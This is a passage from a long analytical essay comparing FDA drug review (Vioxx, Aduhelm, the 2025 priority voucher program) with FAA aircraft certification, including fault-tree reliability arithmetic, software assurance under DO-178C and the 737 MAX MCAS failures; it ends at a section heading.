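In May 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis made by Merck. The review took just under six months, right at the priority deadline. A few more months with the same data would probably not have changed much, even though the timing makes the approval look rushed. About 5,000 people had taken the drug in Merck's trials, many of them briefly, and they showed no clear excess of heart attacks.

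The first strong sign of heart risk came in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients that Merck ran to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. Patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks. Because nobody in the trial took a placebo, Merck could argue that naproxen had protected the heart, and the FDA couldn't dismiss the idea. The agency and Merck did not agree on new label wording until April 2002.

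The heart risk showed up in APPROVe, a trial Merck had designed to find out whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in 2,586 people over about three years. Forty-six patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after some 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US.

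The APPROVe results show why the original review was very unlikely to detect Vioxx's cardiovascular risk. The trial found 1.50 cardiovascular events per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. The international guideline asks for up to 600 people treated for six months, or 300 patient-years. At the APPROVe rates, a group that size would have about 4.5 events on Vioxx and 2.3 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

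A longer trial against placebo would have fixed the problem with Vioxx, and a faster response to the VIGOR trial might have, but more reviewers would not have. In 2000, the FDA could ask a company for another safety study or a stronger label after approval, but it had little power to require either. Congress gave it that power in 2007, partly because of Vioxx. Even a well-staffed review at a single point in time depends on someone who keeps looking afterward and can act on what they find.

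### Aduhelm and the standard of evidence

The approval of Aduhelm in June 2021 damaged the FDA's credibility in a different way. The FDA had enough staff and extended the review by three months. Biogen, the drug's maker, had given the agency detailed data from two large trials, and its specialists had examined them closely.

Aduhelm is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two trials with the same design and stopped both early, in March 2019, because an interim analysis predicted failure. When the remaining data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined about 22% more slowly than those on placebo. Patients on the high dose in the other trial had not declined more slowly, but Biogen still applied for approval.

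FDA statisticians objected that the evidence for Aduhelm was too weak. In November 2020 an advisory committee considered whether the successful trial could count as primary evidence that the drug worked, given that the other trial had failed. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA had told the committee that it was not using the drug's removal of amyloid as grounds for approval, but it then approved the drug on that basis. It granted accelerated approval, a route for serious diseases, because it judged that removing amyloid was "reasonably likely" to help patients.

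Three committee members resigned. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, limited its coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, so one part of the government had declined to rely on another's finding. Congressional investigators criticized the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the committee. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling the drug.

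Later trials of two other antibodies found that clearing amyloid slows decline somewhat, so the FDA's scientific judgment may have been reasonable. But outsiders couldn't check that judgment, and the agency had switched to an easier standard after its experts rejected the evidence under the original one. People who had trusted the process would naturally worry that the FDA had wanted to approve the drug and looked for a rule that would let it.

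### Fewer reviewers and a two-month target

But the FDA's resources shrank in 2025. Its drug center lost about 20% of its staff in a year to retirements, buyouts and resignations, according to the Associated Press report *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026). The agency as a whole still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

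If every 100 staff shorten a review by 3.3 months, losing 20% of even the smaller workforce of 2005 should add about 16 months. No such delay had appeared by September 2025, when the FDA was still meeting nearly all its deadlines for novel drugs. Some of the departures came later, and delays can take time to show. Deadlines also make a shortage harder to see, because an agency that has to decide by a fixed date may do less in each review when it loses staff, and a table of on-time decisions wouldn't show that.

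In June 2025, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced the National Priority Voucher, which would shorten a drug's review from 10–12 months to 1–2 months. To qualify, a drug had to serve a national priority, such as an unmet medical need, US manufacturing or affordability. Makary said the plan would remove idle time without making the scientific review less rigorous.

Several of the early reviews ran late. Reuters reported in January 2026 that four of at least seven reviews under way had slipped by weeks or more. For two of them, internal documents gave the reasons:

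- Reviewers held up Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield for more than a month over side-effect reports, including a death that they considered related to treatment.
- They put back a decision on Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder by two weeks, because of doubts about the trial data and a possible risk of abuse.

In this case, the FDA's missed deadlines may be the best evidence that its reviews were real, even though missed deadlines usually count against an agency. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the FDA's willingness to wait "a very good sign".

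Eli Lilly wanted the usual 60-day completeness check on its application for a weight-loss pill done in one week and settled for two, according to Perrone's sources. Some data on the drug's chemistry seemed to be missing. A senior official told reviewers that they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, told Perrone that the FDA could not do its normal detailed review in one or two months and lacked the resources to try. Peter Stein, former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

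Critics also doubted the program's independence. Vouchers repeatedly went to companies that had agreed to price cuts with the White House. People familiar with the process told Perrone that senior leaders approved drugs by a committee vote in which staff reviewers had no say. Two top FDA officials declined to sign approvals because they doubted whether the program was legal, but Dan Troy, a former chief lawyer at the agency, thought the commissioner had broad discretion to reorganize reviews.

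Some of the companies that stood to gain were also nervous. In KSL's *Some drugmakers quietly concerned about legal risk with speedy FDA review program*, a lawyer explains that manufacturers will bear more of the responsibility for warning patients if plaintiffs persuade a court that the FDA wrote a label too hastily to be reliable. A credible review therefore gives a company some legal protection, which it could lose if the review is rushed.

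The FDA disputes much of this. According to its *FAQs* on the program, the committee of senior officials only makes recommendations, the usual FDA centers decide, and ordinary review teams evaluate the applications. The agency also says that the approval standards are the same as for any other drug, and that work starts before the review period begins, since companies must send in manufacturing data and draft labels at least 60 days before the full application.

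Because companies submit some material early, reviewers don't have to do the whole review from scratch in a month, but that material mostly doesn't cover the hardest safety questions. The FDA requires manufacturing data in advance but only recommends sending clinical and safety data, and Makary described the final trial results as arriving "essentially as an addendum", as quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Marty Makary talks DOGE cuts, new voucher program*. Reviewers could still read the most important evidence last and fastest, at the stage of review that worried Carpenter and colleagues.

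The program may now be over. Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. In November, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the program, but the health department denies this. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) counts 22 vouchers and 12 approvals, several of which came at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. Career scientists are again setting the timelines for the drugs still under review.

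These approvals can't yet show whether a two-month review is safe. Serious side effects often take years to appear, and FDA staff picked some of the early drugs because they would be easy to review. There are also only 12 drugs. Even if none of them ever needed a black-box warning or a safety withdrawal, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate would be 22%, which is higher than the 15% Carpenter found for drugs approved just before their deadlines.

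## How the FAA certifies an aircraft design

Aircraft reviewers have an even harder time than drug reviewers getting enough evidence from tests. The FAA expects any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion hours of flight, and nobody can fly a test airplane for a billion hours. So the agency relies on detailed knowledge of how an aircraft works and how each part can fail, which drug reviewers often lack about drugs. It also relies on the manufacturer's employees to do most of the checking.

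### From application to certificate

A manufacturer starts by briefing the FAA on the airplane it wants to build and applying for a type certificate. The agency assigns a project manager, decides how many staff the project needs and makes a first assessment of the risks. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases, which overlap in practice.

The FAA then sets the certification basis, which is the list of rules the design has to meet. Under *14 C.F.R. Subpart B*, these are normally the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applied, so a new rule doesn't force the manufacturer to redesign an airplane partway through development. An application for a large airliner lasts five years, and a manufacturer that needs longer generally has to accept some newer rules.

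A changed version of an approved airplane, called a derivative, is easier to certify because newer rules apply mainly to the parts that change significantly. The rest can stay under the rules the original airplane met, which may be decades old.

Sometimes a design has a feature that nobody had in mind when the rules were written. The Boeing 777X, for example, has wingtips that fold up to fit at airport gates. No rule covered the risk that an airliner would try to take off with its wingtips folded, so in 2018 the FAA wrote special conditions for the 777X. Special conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. The agency can also grant an exemption, or accept a different design that it considers just as safe.

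Next the manufacturer drafts certification plans, which set out how it will show that the design meets each rule, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA decides whether each method is sound and what result would count as passing. This review serves much the same purpose as the FDA's meetings with drug companies before pivotal trials, but is far more detailed.

A manufacturer can show compliance with some rules by passing a single test. For example, it can show that passengers can escape by filling the cabin with volunteers and getting everyone out within 90 seconds using half the exits. Before an official test, inspectors check that the item being tested matches the drawings, because testing a different item would reveal little about the design.

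The manufacturer flies the airplane first. The FAA joins the official flight tests only after it issues a type inspection authorization, which it can refuse. In May 2021 it turned down Boeing's request to start these tests on the 777X, citing missing data and an earlier flight when the nose pitched without a command from the pilots.

For every rule, the manufacturer has to show that the design complies, and then the FAA, or someone acting for it, has to find that it does. The manufacturer also certifies that the whole design meets the certification basis. After a final board checks that nothing is outstanding, the FAA issues the type certificate. To mass-produce the airplane, the manufacturer also needs a production certificate, for which the FAA examines its factories and quality controls.

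### One in a billion

The FAA requires failures with worse effects to happen less often. The rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains one accepted way to meet it.

| Severity | Effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
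| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

The rule requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". The FAA takes this to mean that nobody expects one to happen during the entire life of all airplanes of that type. The numerical standard is one in a billion, though the agency may accept a calculated rate up to three times higher.

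The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the Concorde program. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the usual derivation, which starts with a goal of no more than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a typical large airliner has about 100 kinds of failure that could cause an accident, dividing the allowance equally leaves each kind one accident per billion hours. The 100 is an assumption, and a modern airliner with a lot of software could have more.

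A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 60,000 hours before retirement will fly 60 million hours in all. A failure that occurs once in a billion hours has about a 6% chance of happening at least once in the life of that fleet. If all 100 kinds of failure were right at the limit, the fleet would average six accidents over its life. The FAA says that its figures are not targets for the accident rate, and actual designs presumably do better than the limit on most kinds of failure.

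A manufacturer could try to demonstrate such a rate by flying. By the rule of three, n hours without a failure support an upper bound of 3/n per hour. To get the bound down to one in a billion:

3/n = 1/1,000,000,000, so n = 3,000,000,000 hours.

One airplane flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to confirm the figure. The whole fleet of 1,000, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. Even decades of airline service can therefore show only that the figure was wrong, not that it was right.

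The regulations require 300 hours of flying to test the reliability of an airplane with a new type of turbine engine, and 150 hours for any other airplane. Three hundred hours without a catastrophe put an upper bound of 1 in 100 per hour on the rate of catastrophes, which is ten million times too weak. Big programs fly thousands of hours in total, but the bound is still far too weak. Test pilots also look for problems at the edges of what the airplane can do, such as at its slowest speeds or with an engine shut down, rather than flying a random sample of flights. Their flights are good evidence about how the airplane behaves in those conditions.

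### Breaking the problem into parts

Engineers don't have enough hours of data to measure the rate of a rare disaster directly, so they calculate it from the rates of more common failures. One tool is a fault tree. The engineer starts with the disaster at the top and works down through everything that could cause it. If two things both have to go wrong, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If either alone would be enough, the engineer adds them, which is accurate as long as both are small.

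Suppose an airplane has one main hydraulic system and one backup to power its flight controls, and will crash if both fail. The main system fails once in a million flight hours. The backup fails once in 100,000 hours, but because it normally sits idle, nobody notices a failure until a mechanic checks it, which happens every 100 hours.

- The chance that the backup is already dead when the crew needs it is at most 100 × 1/100,000 = 1/1,000.
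- The rate at which the main system fails with the backup already dead is 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour.

That just meets the standard. If the mechanic checked the backup only every 1,000 hours, the rate would be ten times too high. The FAA uses the same two figures, one in a million and one in 1,000, in its illustration. The agency requires manufacturers to eliminate hidden failures where practical, and it prefers automatic monitoring to periodic checks.

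The calculation helps because the inputs are easier to measure than the result. By the rule of three, it takes 3 million failure-free hours to support a rate of one failure per million hours, and 300,000 to support one per 100,000. Airlines can accumulate that much experience with similar equipment in about a year. The FAA lets manufacturers use this service history if they can show it is valid for the new airplane.

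But 3.3 million hours of evidence can replace three billion only if the two systems fail independently. If one in a hundred failures of the main system also disabled the backup, say because a bursting tire cut both hydraulic lines, the rate of both failing together would be about 11 times the limit. Manufacturers therefore look for shared causes, such as equipment packed too closely together, fires, bird strikes, and mistakes that a designer or mechanic might make twice.

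Federal rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however rare the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. The FAA makes exceptions only in very narrow cases, such as when the failure is physically implausible. Manufacturers therefore tend to build in redundancy, meaning two or more engines, hydraulic systems or computers, so that the airplane can keep flying when one fails. JAR-25's *AMJ 25.1309*, the older European version of the guidance, warns that one such technique is seldom adequate by itself. Designers also have to separate the systems, provide warnings of failures and limit the damage a failure can do.

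A fault tree is also wrong if the engineers leave out a branch. In 2007, the FAA wrote special conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. Boeing calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, it happened twice in two weeks. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two or more such events by then would have been at most about 1 in 20,000.

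The FAA grounded the fleet for about three months. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's assessment had not allowed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside one battery cell, which could overheat and cause neighboring cells to overheat too. Analyzing the other branches more carefully would not have corrected this. The FAA now states in its guidance that a calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen, and that numbers complement engineering judgment but don't replace it.

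Pilot behavior is even harder to include in a fault tree. The FAA doesn't think anyone can usefully calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake. If specialists conclude that pilots would recognize a problem and could respond without too much work, analysts may assume that the response will succeed. This assumption can hide a large error, as it did with the 737 MAX.

### Software that can't wear out

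Fault trees work best for parts that wear out or break at a measurable rate. Software doesn't wear out, but if it has a bug, it will fail whenever the conditions that trigger the bug occur, and three computers running the same program will fail together.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, explained why testing can't solve this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). To measure a failure rate as low as aviation requires, a tester would have to run the software for an impossibly long time. They considered two ways around the problem:

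- Reliability growth models use the falling rate at which testers find bugs to predict how many failures are still to come. Butler and Finelli showed that these models would still need far too much testing to reach such low rates.
- A manufacturer could ask separate teams to write the same program and let the versions outvote each other. This gives a very low failure rate only if the versions fail independently, and testing can't establish independence at these rates either. The evidence that did exist was discouraging. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program through a million tests and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

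This means that nobody can simply multiply the failure rates of separate versions as in the hydraulic example, though separate versions may still catch some errors.

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, because they have too many states to test or nobody can list them all. It lets manufacturers rely on development assurance instead. For software, they usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard for how to write and check the code. The standard is stricter for software whose failure would be more serious. Manufacturers have to meet 71 objectives if a failure could be catastrophic, 69 if it could be hazardous, 62 if major and 26 if minor.

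Many of these objectives concern the link between requirements and code. Engineers have to trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and account for any code that no requirement calls for. For the most critical software, the tests also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the program lowers the nose only when the airplane is slow and the flaps are up, testers have to show that changing the speed alone changes the result, and that changing the flaps alone does too.

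Meeting all 71 objectives doesn't show how often the software will fail. The argument for the standard is that a careful process leaves few serious bugs, and the main evidence is that airliners have flown with a lot of software, yet coding errors have caused very few accidents. That record is reassuring about the kind of software airliners have used so far. The standard protects less well against mistakes in the requirements, because a program can meet its requirements exactly and still be dangerous.

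### Who makes the findings

The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service has roughly 1,300 to 1,500 employees, a little over a quarter of the FDA's staff for human drug review. They include specialists in structures, engines, electronics, software and human factors, as well as test pilots, flight test engineers and factory inspectors. Only some of them work on new airliners, because the service also covers small planes, helicopters, engines, factories and problems with aircraft already in use.

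FAA staff spend much more time on a single airliner than FDA staff spend on a drug. FAA officials told Congress in 2019 that the agency's staff had spent 110,000 hours on the 737 MAX over five years and had flown or supported 297 test flights. That is about 53 staff-years, or 14 times the FDA's average for a novel drug, even though the MAX was a derivative of an existing design.

The FAA could not review a whole airliner on those hours, so it delegates some of the work. A large manufacturer can apply for an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets it set up a unit of employees to make certain findings for the FAA. The manufacturer pays these employees, but they are supposed to apply the FAA's rules as an FAA engineer would. The agency's procedures for *Type Certification* (2023) apply to them as well as to its own staff. Around 2020, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, roughly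 as many people as the FAA's certification service employed.

The Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that designees, who include both manufacturers' employees and independent specialists, performed more than 90% of the FAA's certification activities. In 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that one manufacturer had approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. Both figures predate the reforms that followed the 737 MAX crashes, and the share may have fallen since. They also give a routine decision about a bracket the same weight as one about the flight controls, so they probably overstate how much of the important work the FAA delegates.

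These figures are hard to reconcile with the heavy government involvement that Stein and colleagues found in aviation. Their paper contrasts aviation with radio devices, for which private auditors do both jobs and the government only judges the auditors. The contrast is legally correct, because a designee acts for the FAA and the agency keeps the final decision. But counting who makes the findings, aircraft certification looks closer to the radio model than the paper suggests.

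The FAA itself sets the certification basis, writes special conditions, grants exemptions and issues the certificate. It can also choose to make any individual finding itself, and is supposed to do so for those that carry the most risk or involve something new. It can later hand a finding over to the manufacturer if the risk looks lower than it first thought.

By law, the FAA can inspect the manufacturer's facilities and records, and can require or conduct any test it needs. But when the FAA delegates a finding, the designee reads the underlying analysis and the agency may receive little more than an approval form. An FAA engineer can ask for the analysis, but must first suspect that it is worth reading. FDA reviewers, by contrast, receive patient data with every application.

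Delegation also makes industry pay some of the cost of review, as user fees do at the FDA. Taxes fund the FAA, which doesn't charge US manufacturers for certification, but manufacturers pay their designees' salaries. Unlike the FDA's pooled fees, that money goes directly from a company to the people reviewing its design. In return, the public gets reviewers who know the airplane best and whom the FAA would struggle to hire.

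### Years of review

The FAA has said that certifying a new type of aircraft usually takes five to nine years, and certifying a derivative takes three to five. Boeing applied for the 787's certificate in March 2003 and received it in August 2011. The FAA has no equivalent of the FDA's ten-month goal, and most of the pressure to finish quickly comes from the manufacturer, which has promised delivery dates to airlines.

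Recent derivatives have taken much longer. Boeing announced in October 2026 that the FAA had certified two more versions of the 737 MAX, the 737-7 in the third quarter and the 737-10 in October. The 737-7 first flew in 2018 and the 737-10 in 2021. The 737-10 won't reach airlines until 2027, according to *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10* (Vasile, 2026).

The 777X is even later. Boeing announced it in 2013 and at first expected to deliver it to airlines in 2020, the year it began flying. By July 2026, FAA staff were joining Boeing's on test flights, according to *Emirates dice que no está dispuesta a aceptar ninguno de los primeros* (Wicho, 2026), a post on a Spanish technology blog.

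A seal in the GE9X engine recently wore out sooner than GE Aerospace expected. In September, GE said it had redesigned the seal and expected FAA approval within a few months, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X entry*. The old seal is good enough for the remaining certification tests, while the new one goes through its own approval for the airplanes that airlines will fly.

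GE was confident that airlines would still get the 777X in 2027. Lufthansa's first deliveries have slipped to the second quarter of that year, according to ch-aviation's *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27*. Airliners.de's *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787* reports that Emirates doesn't expect any until late 2027. Those dates may be too early, since Aviation Week's late 2026 podcast *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* describes certification as heading for another delay.

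Government review took up only part of these 13 years. Much of the time went to designing the airplane and waiting for Boeing and its suppliers to fix problems found in testing. The FAA mainly withheld permission for the next step until they had fixed them. The agency could do that because it had no deadline, although the wait has been expensive for Boeing and its customers.

### After the certificate

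A manufacturer remains responsible for its design for as long as the airplanes fly. It must report certain dangerous failures to the FAA within 24 hours of confirming them, whereas drug companies have 15 days. If the agency finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners to inspect or repair every affected airplane or stop flying it.

Repairs can still take a long time. In February 2021, a fan blade broke in a Pratt & Whitney engine on a Boeing 777 near Denver, and pieces of the engine's casing fell on a suburb. The airplane landed safely. Permanent changes to the casing are not finished. The FAA has given Boeing until 2029 to complete the design work and has extended the deadline for the upgrade to 2033, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Extends Deadline For Pratt-Powered 777 Mods*.

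## The Boeing 737 MAX: a review that did not see the whole design

The FAA certified the first version of the 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a nearly new MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. FAA staff had spent 110,000 hours on the airplane, but the engineers who were supposed to check that software didn't know how powerful it had become.

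Several official inquiries examined how this happened, and they disagree much more about blame than about the facts. The most technical is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The Transportation Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published a timeline in 2020 and an audit in 2021. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (September 2020), written by Democratic staff, blamed Boeing's secrecy and an FAA too close to the company. Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

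### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing. This changed how the airplane handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If the angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. In some tight turns at high speed, the MAX risked failing to meet the FAA's handling rules.

Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack got too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Test flights then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so in 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover that too. Because the stabilizer has to move farther at low speed to have the same effect, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it in one activation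 from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read too high, the software would push the nose down when nothing was wrong. The pilots could move the stabilizer back with a switch on the control column, but MCAS would start again five seconds after they released the switch (FAA, 2020). On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

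The same airplane had the same fault the day before. An extra pilot riding in the cockpit identified the problem and told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the stabilizer motor. Of the three crews in these events, only this one, with the extra pilot, landed safely. The captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know about them.

### The four-second pilot

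Boeing was counting on pilots to deal with a false activation. It assumed that they would take one second to notice the problem and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A full activation of 2.5 degrees takes about nine seconds. In 2016 Boeing's own revised hazard assessment concluded that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to react would be unable to regain control, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

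The four-second reaction time came from the FAA's guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the figure. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for events they expected. Boeing also assumed that pilots would fully undo each activation before the next one, so it considered several activations no worse than one.

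The arithmetic on failure rates was weak too. Boeing rated one kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, so the limit was about one in 10 million flight hours. To meet it, Boeing multiplied the failure rate of the equipment by 1/1,000, the assumed chance that the airplane would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and maneuvers:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The equipment could therefore fail once in 10,000 hours and still pass. The review team objected that the 1/1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run. The figure also made the system look safer than it was, since a bad sensor could set off MCAS in an ordinary climb after takeoff, as it did in both crashes.

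Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for stopping the stabilizer and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In a December 2018 risk analysis, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 fatal accidents over its life, although the FAA's standard for catastrophic failures is that none should be expected. The House committee later made the analysis public.

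### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing applied to certify the MAX in 2012. Its officials decided at an internal meeting in June 2013 to describe MCAS as a modification of an existing system, because they worried that calling it new might lead the FAA to require more pilot training. Southwest Airlines, a key customer, wanted its 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without time in a simulator. Boeing mentioned MCAS only briefly in early meetings with the FAA.

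Some of this may not have been concealment. Boeing engineers told the review team that they didn't consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. The team thought the MAX version differed enough that Boeing should have pointed it out to the FAA's technical staff.

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the work to Boeing employees. By late 2013, it had delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, including the plans that covered MCAS, and by March 2017 it had delegated all 91.

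The low-speed change to MCAS came in the middle of this, and people at the FAA knew different things about it. The agency's test pilots, who were flying the MAX in the summer of 2016, knew that MCAS now worked at low speed. The engineer reviewing the safety assessment did not know about the increase in power when he recommended delegating that assessment to Boeing. The official who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know about it either.

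The engineer couldn't have learned it from the assessment. Revision C of Boeing's MCAS requirements covered only high speeds, Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the airplane with Revision E. Boeing saw no need to update its safety assessment after Revision C because it considered high speed the critical case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any later revision.

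Boeing didn't share two other documents that would have helped. One was the revised hazard assessment with the ten-second figure. The other was an analysis of combined failures, the kind of analysis Europe's aviation regulator had already recommended that Boeing submit. It identified a failed angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely. But it considered only a worst case in which one sensor gave no reading and the other a false one, and Boeing didn't update it when adding MCAS.

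The rules for derivative airplanes made the gap easier to miss. The FAA reviews what the manufacturer has changed and whatever those changes affect. Boeing had carried over the angle-of-attack sensors from the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them. The rules did not clearly require anyone to examine how the sensors affected MCAS, even though that effect was large.

The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that FAA staff concluded an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the system from Boeing's safety assessment. FAA managers were still reviewing the staff's analysis when the second airplane crashed.

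### Would more staff have helped?

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, of whom 24 were engineers, and only six of those engineers were senior. Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 people, or roughly 62 for every FAA engineer. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing airplane program, and some of them were new to the work. The inspector general later counted 47 people in the office. Other parts of the FAA also worked on the MAX, including its test pilots, so these numbers understate the FAA's total effort.

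The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded only that the shortage "may have contributed" to having too few FAA specialists on the project. But it thought that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It expected that engineers who understood the whole system would have asked for a separate analysis of Boeing's unusual use of the stabilizer. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose. With more senior engineers, the FAA could have made the MCAS findings itself and had time to ask such questions.

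More staff would have helped less with the missing information. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing didn't identify MCAS as one. A larger team reading the same outdated assessment would have lacked the same information, unless someone went looking for what it left out. A rule requiring Boeing to report every change to a safety assessment would have been cheaper than more staff and probably more reliable. So would a conversation between the FAA's test pilots and the engineer reviewing the paperwork.

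The four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, so hiring more of the same engineers would not have fixed it. More specialists in human factors, the study of how people use machines and make mistakes with them, might have questioned the number, but the agency had very few. Testing ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, without telling them what would go wrong, would have been better still.

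Schedule pressure affected both the FAA and Boeing, which was racing to compete with a new Airbus. As Gates reported, the inspector general described a culture in the FAA's Boeing office "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules", and cited cases in which Boeing managers had pushed delegated employees to approve work without enough time to review it. These employees had to try to settle problems internally before taking them to the FAA, and had to file a summary if they talked to an FAA engineer. More staff would have eased the FAA's workload, but Boeing would still have controlled the careers of the people making most of the findings.

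A shortage of experienced staff was probably a cause of the crashes, but fixing it would have prevented them only if the FAA had also assigned the new staff to examine MCAS directly. The amount of review seems to have mattered less than which parts of the design it covered, and the FAA's second review of the MAX supports this.

### The second review

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, after several other countries had done so, and cleared it to fly again on November 18, 2020.

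| | First certification | Review before return to service |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About five years | More than 22 months, including work before the grounding |
| FAA staff time | 110,000 hours | More than 60,000 hours |
| FAA testing | Flew or supported 297 test flights | About 50 hours in flight or simulators |
| Main subject | All the changes from the previous 737 | MCAS and related systems, procedures and training |
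| Who made the findings on MCAS | Mostly Boeing employees | FAA staff |

The second review took little more than half as many hours as the first but covered a much narrower subject. If FAA staff had spread their original 110,000 hours evenly over the 91 certification plans, each plan would have received about 1,200 hours. In the second review they spent 50 times that, mostly on one function and the systems around it. They also analyzed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator testing.

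Outsiders also had a bigger part in the return to service. In the original certification, European and Canadian regulators had reviewed some of Boeing's development process. This time, several foreign authorities received the same data from Boeing as the FAA did and reached their own conclusions. The FAA also set up a board of experts who had not worked on the original certification, some of them from other government agencies, and Boeing and the FAA adopted its recommendations.

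Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and always leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose. The reviewers also found a very rare computer failure that could have moved the stabilizer and required the crew to react quickly. Boeing added a monitor to stop that movement. A second hazard in the same part of the airplane suggests that the first review had not examined that part deeply enough.

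The second time, however, the reviewers had data from two crashes showing where to look, and Boeing couldn't deliver the airplane until it had answered their questions. Without those advantages, a first review with the same staff and hours might still have missed the problem.

The evidence about pilots remained the weakest part. In a staff report, the Senate Commerce Committee alleged that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times during recertification. The inspector general later found that the FAA lacked quantifiable data on human factors, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. The redesign made reaction time less important, though, because the FAA now required the airplane to stay safe after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, even if the crew was slow to carry out the emergency procedure.

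### The 2020 law and delegation since

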